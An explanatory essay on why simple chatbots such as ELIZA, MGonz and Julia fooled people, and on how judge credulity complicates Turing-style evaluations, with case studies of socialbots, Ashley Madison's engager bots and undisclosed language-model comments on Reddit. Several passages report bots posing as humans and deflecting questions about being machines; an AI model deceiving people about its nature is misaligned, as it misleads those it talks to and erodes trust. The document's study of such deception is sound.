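# Why simple bots fool people, and what this means for tests of machine ability

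## What does a test measure when its score is a person's verdict?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The earliest, from the 1960s, were simple bots that matched keywords in what a user typed and sent back stock replies. They had little or no memory and no model of what anyone had said, yet some people still took them for human. This matters because researchers often measure machines by the impression they make on people. In a human-judged evaluation, the score is a person's verdict, rating or preference, with no known answer or outcome to check it against. The most famous proposal of this kind is the Turing test.

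### The imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a question about a game. At first, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. The woman tries to help, and Turing supposed that her best strategy was to tell the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He called the hidden players "witnesses", and later researchers often call the interrogator the judge.

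In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a witness to add 34,957 to 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, so an examiner would mark the answer wrong. In the imitation game, however, the pause and the mistake both count in the witness's favour, because people are slow at sums and make mistakes in them. Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make mistakes on purpose.

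Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would tell the machine from the human at most 70 per cent of the time. The machine would then be picked as the human in at least 30 games out of 100. A judge who guesses between two witnesses is right half the time, so Turing's judges could still do somewhat better than chance.

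Many later writers treat that 30 per cent as the pass mark. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call it arbitrary, doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success, and prefer 50 per cent, where judges do no better than chance. Another option, listed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is to return to Turing's opening question and compare the judge's errors with those in the game between a man and a woman. Turing's later remarks also count against treating 30 per cent as the pass mark. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said in a 1952 radio discussion that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If he expected 30 per cent by about 2000 but real success no earlier than 2052, he can hardly have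 regarded 30 per cent as success.

The 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and says which is the human. Its score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Most experimenters have used a two-party test, in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Its score is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which the judge says "human". Jones and Bergen say this form is popular because it is easier to run and because the result does not depend on how human another witness seems. Turing also considered two-party tests. In 1950 he compared the game without its third player to an oral examination, used to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the 1952 broadcast he described a jury whose members each question a single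 hidden player. The weakness he saw was that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

The opposite kind of judge, who believes whoever she talks to, causes as much trouble. In a two-party test she gives every machine, however crude, a pass rate of 100 per cent. In a three-party test she finds both witnesses convincing but has to pick one as the human, so she picks the machine about half the time. The forced choice lowers the machine's score to about 50 per cent, which is also what a perfect imitator would get from an excellent judge.

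### How ELIZA works

A very simple program can keep a conversation going with such a judge. The standard example is ELIZA, which people used by typing at a terminal connected to a large shared computer. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described it in *ELIZA* (1966). The program itself only applies rules, which are kept in a separate file called the script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, makes ELIZA respond roughly as a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school would, encouraging patients to talk by reflecting their own statements back to them. The whole script fits on two pages of the journal that published it.

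Suppose a user types "I remember my first piano." With the DOCTOR script, ELIZA handles the sentence as follows.

1. It reads from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. Three words are on the list: "I", which has rank 0, "remember", which has rank 5, and "my", which has rank 2. "Remember" has the highest rank, so its rules apply.
2. During the same pass it swaps the pronouns. "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your", which leaves "you remember your first piano".
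3. It tries the templates stored under "remember". The top one is: any number of words, then "you remember", then any number of words. The sentence fits, and the template splits it into four pieces: nothing at all, "you", "remember", and "your first piano".
4. It takes a reply template from the list attached to that pattern, here "Do you often think of" plus the fourth piece, and prints DO YOU OFTEN THINK OF YOUR FIRST PIANO.

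A therapist could reasonably ask this, yet the script contains nothing about pianos. Next the user types "Neighbours sold it last winter." None of these words is a keyword. For such cases the script has a short list of remarks that suit almost any sentence, such as "Please go on". The program prints the first remark on the list, I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. A patient would probably take this as a request to explain.

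So the user explains, "I remember nothing about it." ELIZA picks the same keyword, and the sentence fits the same template. The program rotates through its reply templates to delay repeating itself, and the next one is "Does thinking of", the fourth piece, "bring anything else to mind". It prints DOES THINKING OF NOTHING ABOUT IT BRING ANYTHING ELSE TO MIND. Every rule has worked as Weizenbaum designed it, because the program inserts the fourth piece whatever it is, and this time it was a denial. Weizenbaum used a nonsense word to show that a rule can turn any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means.

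ELIZA does have a limited memory. Weizenbaum explained that when "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy and may print it later in reply to a sentence with no keywords. In his published sample conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

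Readers could easily take that for a therapist's insight. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) hoped that readers had found the conversation smooth and natural, then told them that any continuity they perceived was an illusion they had supplied themselves. Apart from that last reply, each of the machine's lines responds only to the sentence just before it. The sample is also a poor guide to how ELIZA usually performed. Berry and Ciston (2024) found differing versions of the conversation in the archives, along with hand-edited records, and concluded that someone had tidied the text before publication.

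### Confiding in a program and mistaking it for a person

Weizenbaum was startled by how people behaved with the program when they knew what it was. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time, asked one day to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in 1967, yet after typing a few sentences she turned and asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR quickly and deeply, and that very short exposure to a simple program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

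This tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a very simple program, even when one knows it is a program, is now called the ELIZA effect. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as reading far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that computers have put together, a definition Berry and Ciston also give.

The founding anecdote is weak evidence for so large a claim. It is a single incident, reported by the program's own author. Berry and Ciston once wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites, though they have since written that they know the secretary's name with a high degree of certainty. Her request for privacy also has an ordinary explanation. People want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's more general observation, that many users treated the program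 as a confidant, probably deserves more weight than the famous story, but he published no counts.

The secretary knew ELIZA was a machine, so if she made a mistake, it was about how much a machine could understand. Other users were wrong about whether they were talking to a machine at all. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript of a story told by the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow, contains a clearer case, in which a vice president of Bobrow's firm typed to a version of ELIZA believing he was typing to Bobrow. Given that belief, it was sensible to assume that the other party understood English. His mistake was the belief itself, which he could have held without being impressed by the replies.

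The vice president's case is one of naturalistic deception, in which a person takes a program for a human in ordinary life, without any warning that a machine might be present. Writers on the subject often confuse this with the ELIZA effect, though either can occur without the other. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their experiment partly to quantify the ELIZA effect, but they counted how often judges called it human. A judge can identify ELIZA correctly and still feel that it listened to her, or call it human because he took its odd replies for a person joking, yet feel that nobody had understood him.

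### An able system or a credulous judge

Both mistakes raise the same difficulty in measuring machines. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it impresses anyone. Credulity is a judge's readiness to credit a system with humanity or ability on evidence that a system without that quality could also produce. Either can increase the score, and the verdict doesn't show which one did. Jones and Bergen call this a central challenge in interpreting the Turing test, since a system might do well because it imitates people expertly or "because the interrogators are very credulous".

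In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the properties of the thing itself. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes this remark in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) and argues that the imitation game is an experiment on the interrogator. She says it would be a very poor indirect test of the machine, because the interrogator might be very gullible. Proudfoot is interested in what Turing meant by thinking, but the measurement problem remains whatever he meant, and it also applies to judges who are not gullible. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) describes the Turing test as an evaluation of the judge as well as of the machine, because a judge can tell people from programs only if she has a fairly accurate idea of how each behaves.

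Jones and Bergen's own figures, from May 2024, show that the same score can have different explanations. In their two-party test, each judge had a five-minute conversation with one witness. The judges called GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, human in 54 per cent of conversations. An excellent imitator facing careful judges could get that score, but so could any program if the judges were guessing at random. The judges also called the real people human only 67 per cent of the time, so a low score need not mean that the witness lacks human abilities. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people now expect more of machines, and so suspect each other more.

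The 54 per cent is informative because judges from the same pool, under the same conditions, called ELIZA human in only 22 per cent of conversations. The judges were therefore not accepting every witness as human. Outside the laboratory there is usually no such comparison. Jones and Bergen think their result probably sets a lower bound on how often such systems could deceive people in ordinary life, where a person may not be on the lookout for a machine. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it, because every judge knew that the witness might be a program.

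## Which simple programs have fooled people who were not expecting one?

In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum proposed experiments on people who had no such warning. The subjects would believe that a person at a similar typewriter in another room was writing the replies. He also wondered how an experimenter might make the program worse, step by step, to find the point at which they stopped believing it. He never ran these experiments, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history by the programmer Jeff Shrager. Most of the evidence that simple bots fool people outside experiments therefore comes from accidents, pranks and embarrassed victims.

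### The vice president at the teletype

The earliest well-documented case involves Bobrow's vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm near MIT. In *A Turing Test Passed*, Bobrow describes how the vice president, who was in charge of selling the firm's Telcomp computing service, came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a demonstration. On its teletype, an electric typewriter connected to the machine, he found a note telling users to type all messages there and end them with a full stop. Somebody who had just got DOCTOR running in the programming language Lisp had left the note. Bobrow often used the computer from home at night, so the vice president assumed the teletype connected him to Bobrow.

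A man who thought he was typing to his colleague Bobrow asked whether he could use the computer that morning. The program replying in Bobrow's place printed "Why do you ask?" He explained that he might make some extra sales, and it printed a question about why he wasn't sure. When he typed that this was ridiculous, it printed a question about what he meant. Its six replies looked like obstruction from a colleague who could simply have said yes. Finally he gave his number and told Bobrow to phone him, but the program printed nothing because he had left out the full stop it needed to produce a reply.

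The silence infuriated the vice president. He woke Bobrow with a phone call and demanded to know why he was being so snotty. Bobrow asked what he meant by "why am I being snotty to you", which is roughly what DOCTOR would have printed. The vice president angrily read him the dialogue while Bobrow laughed. It took Bobrow some time to convince him that he had been typing to a computer. The vice president had noticed that the replies were unhelpful, but he thought Bobrow was being rude.

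He was probably talking to a program by Bernie Cosell, who worked at the firm. Cosell says on *eliza clones*, a web page about early copies of ELIZA, that he wrote his Lisp version to learn the language and worked only from Weizenbaum's article. That article came out in January 1966, and the Computer History Museum's catalogue dates another version of the story, Bobrow's *POSTSCRIPT : How ELIZA Passed the Turing Test*, to 1967. If both dates are right, the incident happened in 1966 or 1967.

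Teaching notes from the University of Miami include both Bobrow's dialogue and a later version with almost the same plot and punch line. In the later version, the man asleep at home is Weizenbaum, the angry caller is a colleague of his, and the phone rings at four in the morning. Bobrow's version is more trustworthy because he took the phone call himself.

### MGonz and the stranger in Iowa

Cosell's program spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a version by Shrager in BASIC, the language of most home computers. The magazine's founder estimates that the magazine and a later book distributed about a quarter of a million copies of it. By the 1980s, a student might write an ELIZA for fun.

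Mark Humphrys, a computer science student at University College Dublin, wrote his program in 1987. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) explains that he kept ELIZA's pattern matching but replaced its sympathetic therapist with a foul-mouthed and unpredictable persona. The program insulted people, asked about their sex lives and disbelieved their answers. If a message began "You are", the program printed one of seven retorts that repeated the rest of the sentence, such as "i know i am [rest of sentence] dont rub it in". If the first word was "yes", it printed "i dont believe it".

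Other students liked it, but they knew what it was. In February 1989 Humphrys connected it to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities around the world. BITNET users could leave a program running after they logged out to handle incoming messages, usually an answering machine that told people when the user would be back. Humphrys changed his answering machine to pass each message to the chat program, which he renamed MGonz. For every message, the system made a fresh copy of MGonz, inserted up to fifty characters of what the person had typed, ran the copy once and sent back the result. Nothing carried over to the next message, so MGonz could not even return to an earlier remark, as ELIZA could.

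Several people who came across MGonz that spring, not expecting a program, backed off almost at once. But on 2 May someone at Drake University in Iowa wrote to Humphrys's account and stayed for an hour and a half. His first message was "finger", which, as Christian explains in *Mind vs. Machine*, was a command that asked for basic information about a user. MGonz told him to stop being cryptic and to speak in full sentences. He asked whether this was Mark, and MGonz replied that Mark wasn't there and had left it to deal with cretins like him.

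The stranger noticed something odd early in the conversation, according to the time-stamped log that Humphrys has posted. In the first nineteen minutes, MGonz announced five times that it was not talking to him any more, but each time it answered his next message, usually within about five seconds. He typed its repeated phrases back and complained about them. He asked whether two people were using the account, and then whether all these silly sayings were "on some sort of control". At 20:31 he wrote that MGonz sounded like a robot that repeats everything. MGonz then asked when he had last had sex, and he answered and stayed for about another seventy minutes.

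Sex came up by accident, because his question about two people on the account contained the word "there", which matched something on a list of sex words. After that he mostly kept the subject going himself. The program could not remember asking when he had last had sex, but he kept trying to defend himself. He first said "yesterday", conceded ten minutes later that it had been more than a day, and later gave a date and an approximate time.

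The log contains other clues that MGonz was a program. Within 46 minutes of his first message, MGonz had printed the same insult ten times. Twice it sent only the word "nil", which Lisp uses for an empty result, and he didn't comment on it. When he demanded something new, the word "new" matched a list about holidays, and MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city. He took this as an improvement and remarked that "he said something different".

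He explained the repetition by supposing that a slow typist had stored his favourite phrases and was sending each one with a single command. Humphrys calls this a fantastic theory, which seems a little unfair, because the stranger had correctly worked out that the phrases were ready-made. His mistake was to think that a person was choosing among them. In his last message he still asked whether the sayings were canned because the other person typed slowly. MGonz sent the usual insult, and he gave up.

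It isn't certain that the man talking to MGonz was fooled throughout, since Humphrys never found out who he was and so nobody could ask him. About twenty minutes in, the man wrote that this was becoming fun, and he spent some of his time typing rows of z's, so he may have been amusing himself as well as arguing. But he also asked MGonz whether it stored phrases because it typed slowly, which people do not usually ask a program. Humphrys might also have helped fool him, since he could insert his own replies into a MGonz conversation from another computer, and he admits to confusing a friend by sending messages through the system. But in Christian's account, Humphrys had left the building for the day and was stunned to find the log the next morning.

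### Two players who met Julia

Unlike MGonz, the program Julia did useful work. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for muds, which are shared text worlds where players type to talk to each other and move between rooms. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how Julia logged in as a human player would. It mapped the rooms, gave directions and carried messages between players who were online at different times. Its persona was a woman, and much of its code dealt with detecting and deflecting sexual advances.

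Julia recorded far more than ELIZA did, including who had recently attacked it, but its way of reading a sentence was hardly more advanced. It looked for particular strings of letters in a particular order, with any text between them. Foner prints some code that Julia shared with a sister program, including 24 patterns for detecting suggestions that it was a machine. A message containing "are", "you" and "computer" in that order would match one of them, and the program would choose more or less at random from a few evasive replies. When a woman who knew Julia was a program asked whether it was human, it answered "Is the Pope Polish?", which implied yes because the Pope at the time was Polish.

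Starting in July 1992, a player courted Julia for 13 days. Mauldin released about half of the log, changing the man's name to Barry and leaving out the more indecent proposals. He says he did not adjust the program's replies to suit Barry from day to day.

Barry noticed Julia's speed first. On 14 July he asked how it had answered so fast, and it replied "So?" Five days later he asked again, twice and angrily, and each time Julia said it was sorry, but its map didn't seem to work. On 20 July he asked whether it was synthetic. None of the patterns that Foner prints would have caught this question, because they cover words such as "robot", "machine", "computer" and "program", but not "synthetic". Julia replied that it couldn't understand him, which a person might also have said, and Barry changed the subject. Later that day he asked whether it was real or a recording, and it replied that it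 was as real as he was. He asked how, in that case, it answered so quickly. Julia said that it had PMS (premenstrual syndrome), and he promised not to bother it during this "chemical imbalance".

By the next day, Julia's replies fit the conversation even less well. When Barry said that he too would like a baby some day, Julia gave him the date and the time to the second. It also told him that hockey was its topic. This line was apparently left over from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people, for which Mauldin had given Julia hockey as its subject. Barry said that he loved hockey. When Julia asked whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, he guessed that it was real. Later he wrote that he gave up, said he thought it was fake, and asked if he was right. Julia replied, "That's what I can't tell you."

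On 22 July Barry asked some other players whether Julia was real, because it said the same things every time. One of them told him, twice, that it was all macros, and Barry replied that he needed to do some programming. A macro is a stored phrase or series of commands that a user can set off in one go, so Julia could still have been a person who used a great many of them. The stranger in Iowa had come up with the same explanation himself.

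The log stops there, and Mauldin could not tell whether Barry ever understood. Foner was unsure "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one". Years later, Mauldin told Quittner, a journalist at *Time*, that Barry had taken Julia's brush-offs for coyness.

Barry's exchange with Julia lasted thirteen days, but for most of that time nobody was typing. The published half of the log has about sixty messages from Barry, on six dates. The stranger in Iowa talked to MGonz for an hour and a half and sent more than a hundred messages in the first hour. If the unpublished half of Barry's log is about the same size, his whole courtship probably involved fewer messages than the conversation with MGonz.

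Julia also deceived a student named Lara, who had no romantic interest in it. Foner interviewed Lara a few days after she first met Julia and was careful not to tell her that Julia was a program. Lara described Julia as a keen fan of the Pittsburgh Penguins, an ice hockey team, and found it strange that Julia did not know what the Stanley Cup was. She thought Julia might have been joking. Julia had also asked her whether she was a hockey fan, then asked again a few days later. Lara thought Julia had poor social skills and tried to be patient, and she wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down's syndrome. She then started to avoid Julia because it talked only about hockey.

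She had already seen better evidence without recognising it. She told Foner that Julia was almost always connected and seldom idle, a combination experienced players used to spot bots. After the interview she went back and talked to Julia for about another half an hour. Within five or ten minutes she realised from the repeated questions that Julia was a bot, and she later checked with someone who knew. The interview may have helped her, because a researcher's curiosity about one odd player suggests there is something to find out.

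Other people later put simple bots on public chat services without announcing them. Gagne (2001) describes how people tried to chat with AOLiza, an ELIZA program connected to an AOL Instant Messenger account, because they thought it was a real person. Humphrys dates AOLiza from 2000 and reports that AOL was unhappy about it. He also describes Jenny18, a bot that posed as a woman seeking sexual chat on the chat network IRC in 2001 and 2002.

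### Four months of letters from Ivana

Robert Epstein, a psychologist, should have been much harder to fool than any of these people. He had directed the Loebner Prize in the early 1990s. When he described in a 2007 magazine article how a program had fooled him, he was also editing the book that would contain Humphrys's chapter on MGonz.

In *From Russia, with Love*, Epstein (2007) describes a correspondence that began with a photograph of an attractive woman on an online dating service. She supposedly lived near him in California, and he assumed from her choppy English that she had immigrated recently. She soon admitted that she lived in Russia, but her emails were warm and her pictures appealing, so he kept writing to "Ivana", as he calls her.

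After two months he was uneasy, though he says he was not exactly suspicious. They had never spoken by phone, and she was vague about meeting. Her letters kept describing her mother and her friends but never mentioned films, books or politics, and when he commented on the Russian president's latest crackdown, she seemed to ignore it. He could easily explain much of this, since online dating is often slow and a foreigner may write poor English.

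In January, Ivana wrote that she had been walking in a park with a friend. Epstein wondered whether people in Nizhny Novgorod really do that in the dead of winter, so he looked up the weather and found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (about −11°C) and snowing heavily. He asked her about it, then sent other questions that demanded specific replies, but she answered none of them. Finally he sent a line of random letters, signed with love. He received another long letter about her mother, and concluded that he had been writing to a computer program for nearly four months.

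That conclusion is an inference. Nobody ever inspected Ivana's code or identified a programmer, and Epstein only supposes that one exists "somewhere in Europe or Russia (most likely)". His gibberish test showed that the sender was not reading his letters. A program would behave like that, but so would a swindler who pasted prepared letters into emails to dozens of men without reading their replies. Epstein mentions no request for money, which counts somewhat against the swindler, though a request might have come later. If Ivana was a program, it may have been even simpler than ELIZA. Sending the next letter in a fixed series whenever an email arrives requires no keyword matching, and Epstein's description of the letters as "only marginally responsive" gives little reason to assume anything more complex.

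### How good the records are

MGonz is the best documented of these cases because anyone can read the log and check Humphrys's interpretation against it. The log even includes clues that the stranger missed. But readers have to infer what he believed from what he typed. The same is true of Barry's log, and Mauldin also chose which half of it to release.

Epstein reported his own beliefs, but he wrote after deciding that Ivana was a program, and he quotes only a short passage from one of her letters. Lara's evidence is less affected by hindsight, because Foner recorded her first impressions while she still thought Julia was a person. The vice president left no account of his own, and Bobrow wrote down the dialogue as a funny story about a colleague. Such stories survive because somebody enjoyed them, so they are a poor guide to how often simple bots fool people.

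| Case | Setting | Length | How it ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president, 1966 or 1967 | Office teletype | Six replies | A missing full stop, then a phone call | Bobrow's recollection, with dialogue |
| MGonz, 1989 | BITNET messages | An hour and a half | The stranger gave up | Full log |
| Julia and Barry, 1992 | Mud | 13 days, on and off | Unknown; the log stops | Partial log, about half |
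| Julia and Lara, about 1993 | Mud | At least several days, on and off | She noticed the repeated questions | Her own account, partly from before she knew |
| AOLiza, from 2000 | AOL Instant Messenger | Many separate chats | Varied | Partial logs |
| Jenny18, 2001–2 | IRC | Many separate chats | Varied | Partial logs |
| Ivana, reported 2007 | Dating service and email | Nearly four months | A reply to gibberish | Epstein's own recollection; program inferred, never inspected |

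## How often does it happen when the failures are counted too?

Humphrys doesn't say how many people came across MGonz without warning and backed off before the stranger in Iowa stayed. If ten people met the program, one in ten had a long conversation with it, but if 200 did, the rate was only one in 200. A single success among an unknown number of contacts doesn't give a rate, which is the selection problem with anecdotes. Similarly, no one has counted the men, if there were any, who wrote to Ivana for a week and lost interest.

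It is also hard to tell which conversations were failures, because people leave rude conversations whether or not they suspect a machine. In one of the short exchanges that Humphrys prints, a friend greeted him by a mock-Latin nickname and MGonz called the friend a little man. The friend objected and asked where Humphrys was. He seems to have believed that he was talking to Humphrys, so the program may have fooled him too, if only for a minute.

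To calculate how often people are fooled, researchers therefore need to count everyone who encountered the program and have some measure of what each person believed. Those who have released bots among unsuspecting people could usually count the people involved, but had to infer people's beliefs from their behavior.

### Friend requests from 102 invented people

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on Facebook with 102 socialbots, programs that each control a social network account and pass as its owner. The researchers made the profiles by hand, 49 of men and 53 of women. The only text the bots posted was status updates copied from an online collection of quotations. Over eight weeks, the bots sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055 of them, or 36 per cent.

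That average combines two different rates. The bots first sent requests to 5,053 users picked at random, of whom 976 (19.3 per cent) accepted. Female profiles had a higher acceptance rate than male ones (22.3 against 15.9 per cent). The bots then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, so each recipient had at least one friend in common with the sender. Of these 3,517 people, 1,921 (54.6 per cent) accepted, and the rate rose to as much as 80 per cent as the number of mutual friends grew. The two acceptance counts add up to 158 fewer than the total of 3,055. The Register (2011) gives 2,079 acceptances (59 per cent) for the later requests, which matches the total.

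The bots imitated people no better in the later weeks than in the first, so something else must have caused the increase. Mutual friends are the obvious explanation, but probably not the whole one. The later recipients were friends of people who had already accepted a stranger, and they may have been more willing to accept strangers themselves.

The share of random users who were fooled may be higher or lower than the 19 per cent who accepted the bots' requests. A user can accept a request without thinking about who sent it. Boshmaf and colleagues found that random users with more friends were more likely to accept, which suggests habit more than a judgement about the sender. A user who refuses may also be quite sure that the sender is a real woman he doesn't know. Knowing how many people accept requests from real strangers with similar profiles would help, but the experiment had no such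 comparison.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all with female profiles, and the researchers found that it did so because users had flagged them as spam. The number of blocked accounts doesn't show how many of the thousands of recipients complained, or whether they suspected a program or just a nuisance. In a pilot study, the researchers left out the status updates and didn't first make the bots friends with one another, and Facebook blocked 93 per cent of the 15 accounts. The updates, which were borrowed quotations, and the initial friendships between bots seem to have made a considerable difference.

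### Followers for half-nonsense

In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2015) ran a comparable experiment with 120 bots over 30 days. They assigned each bot one of three lists of 200 people to follow. Half the bots posted only tweets copied from other users. The rest mixed copied tweets with the output of a Markov generator, a program that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a sample of real text. One of its tweets read "take me to fernandos and you'll see", and another broke off mid-sentence.

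The bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 different users, and 1,991 replies, mentions, retweets and "favourites" from 1,187 users. These totals don't give a rate, because there is no count of the people who saw the bots and ignored them. The three lists held at most 600 people, so at least 1,352 of the followers came from outside them. Following a bot is also a weak sign that a user thought it was human, because some users follow back almost anyone who follows them, and the bots themselves had a similar rule.

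Bots that posted generated sentences gained about as many followers, on average, as bots that posted only human writing. Freitas and colleagues conclude that Twitter users cannot tell the two apart, possibly because so many real tweets are ungrammatical. But the result would be the same if users followed bots without reading their tweets first. The comparison may also be missing some of the least convincing bots, because the researchers excluded the 38 of 120 that Twitter suspended during the month. Bots using the Markov generator were more likely to be suspended.

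### What men paid for on Ashley Madison

Following an account is free, so a payment might seem better evidence of belief. Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want affairs. Men could join for free but had to buy credits to write to anyone. For years the company ran programs, which staff called engagers, that contacted men from the profiles of invented women.

In August 2015 hackers published some of Ashley Madison's data and code. The journalist Annalee Newitz analysed them in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* and found 70,572 bot accounts, all but 43 of them female. The bots had sent mail to 20 million of the site's 31 million men and started chats with about 11 million. Their opening lines came from a list that included "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". The code contained a few longer remarks for men who answered, but Newitz could not tell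 whether the bots had any others.

Three columns in the leaked database recorded when a bot had last contacted each member. Newitz had to correct an earlier article that had treated them as a record of when members last read their messages or chatted. The leaked tables held no record of human activity, so they show 20 million contacts but no replies. Humphrys's evidence on MGonz lacks a count of contacts, though it includes a detailed record of one man's replies.

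The company's internal documents offer a partial substitute. Newitz, quoted in Salon (2015), reported that 80 per cent of first purchases came from men who were trying to reach a bot. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison's Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* splits this into 59 per cent who bought credits after a bot had contacted them and 21 per cent who wanted to message a fake account. The 80 per cent is a share of purchases, so it leaves out the men who ignored the bots and bought nothing, and it does not mean that the bots fooled four men in five. The Next Web (2015) pointed out that there was no real data on how often a bot got a user to pay.

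Figures from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took the company to court, give a rough sense of scale. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) reports 15.8 million male profiles from the United States and just over 1.4 million Americans who paid for any service between 2002 and 2015. If all of those customers were men and 80 per cent of them first paid to reach a bot, that would be about 1.1 million men, or 7 per cent of the male profiles. If bots also contacted the same share of men in the United States as they did worldwide, it would be about 11 per cent of the men they contacted. The calculation mixes sources and periods, and one man may have had several profiles, so it gives only an order of magnitude, but roughly one in ten is far below the 80 per cent among paying customers.

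Even an exact figure would only measure how many people paid, which may differ from how many were fooled. Packages of credits cost between $60 and $290, according to the passage in Salon, and a man could believe the woman was real and still decide not to pay. Another man might have thought the chance that she was real was no better than even, and paid anyway. The company also paid people to chat with members, so some customers may have talked to a human employee.

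The FTC alleged that members could not tell an engager's profile from a real one, because staff had built the fake profiles from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for a year or more. A man without credits saw a plausible profile and a message such as "hi", which a real woman might well have sent. He could not ask her a question until he had paid. His first purchase is therefore weak evidence about whether the program could sustain a conversation, or how he would have judged one.

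The company settled the case, and Fortune (2016) reported that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Fortune also reported that the company had acknowledged the bots a few months earlier, after an audit by Ernst & Young.

### Asking people to sort bots from humans

Researchers can ask people directly whether they are looking at a bot, but asking tells them that bots are present. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) showed 247 paid online workers from 42 countries Twitter accounts that the researchers had already classified. The workers labelled each account as genuine or as a spambot, an automated account that spreads advertising or propaganda. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority label was taken as the verdict.

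Such a test needs both a hit rate, the share of bots that the workers call bots, and a false-alarm rate, the share of real people they call bots. A worker who labelled every account a bot would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing bots from people at all.

| Accounts shown | Number | Workers called them bots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91 per cent (hits) |
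| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24 per cent (hits) |
| Genuine people | 1,377 | 110 | 8 per cent (false alarms) |

The workers were good at spotting the traditional spambots, which repeatedly posted job offers. This was to be expected, since the researchers had kept only people who were right on more than 70 per cent of a set of easy test accounts. The same workers missed three-quarters of the social spambots, which have fuller profiles and hide their advertising or propaganda among harmless posts.

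The workers did even worse than their 24 per cent average on one group of social spambots. These bots had worked for a candidate for mayor of Rome, whose marketing firm ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. They used stolen photographs and invented biographies, posted a few quotations and songs a day, and all retweeted the candidate within minutes whenever he tweeted. The workers called 8.0 per cent of these accounts bots, almost the same as the 7.9 per cent of real people they called bots. They therefore could not tell this group from real people, and probably caught the few they did by chance. They did better with bots that advertised products on Amazon, catching 51 per cent.

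The Rome bots did so well partly because people had created much of what they posted. A worker who thought that a person had written the quotation or the song was right. The accounts were recognizable as bots because hundreds of them did the same thing at the same time. Cresci and colleagues identified them by comparing groups of accounts, but the workers had to judge each account on its own.

Ordinary Twitter users also took some of the Rome bots for people, or at least treated them as people. Cresci and colleagues found tens of users who had tried to start a conversation with the bots, usually by replying to a quotation. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which covers the same bots, reports that none of these users got an answer. Writing to an account is better evidence than following it that a user thought it was a person. But each account had thousands of followers, and the number of people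 who read a quotation and didn't reply is unknown.

The false-alarm rate may also be a little too low. To confirm that their genuine accounts belonged to people, the researchers sent questions to random Twitter users and kept those who answered. People who answer a stranger's question may have livelier accounts than people who don't, and so may be easier to recognise as human. An earlier study, *Social Turing Tests*, used fake accounts from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, and tested both experts and paid online workers. *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion* (2017) reports that human detectors in that study almost never took a real person for a fake. How well people detect bots evidently depends a good deal on which bots they have to find, so no single figure can describe it.

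### Capable systems used without warning

Language models can respond to what a person has written, which none of these bots could do. In 2025 the public learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted comments written by language models in a debating forum on Reddit to study whether they changed people's minds. The researchers used invented identities and didn't tell the forum's users. They reported in a draft paper that users had never raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments.

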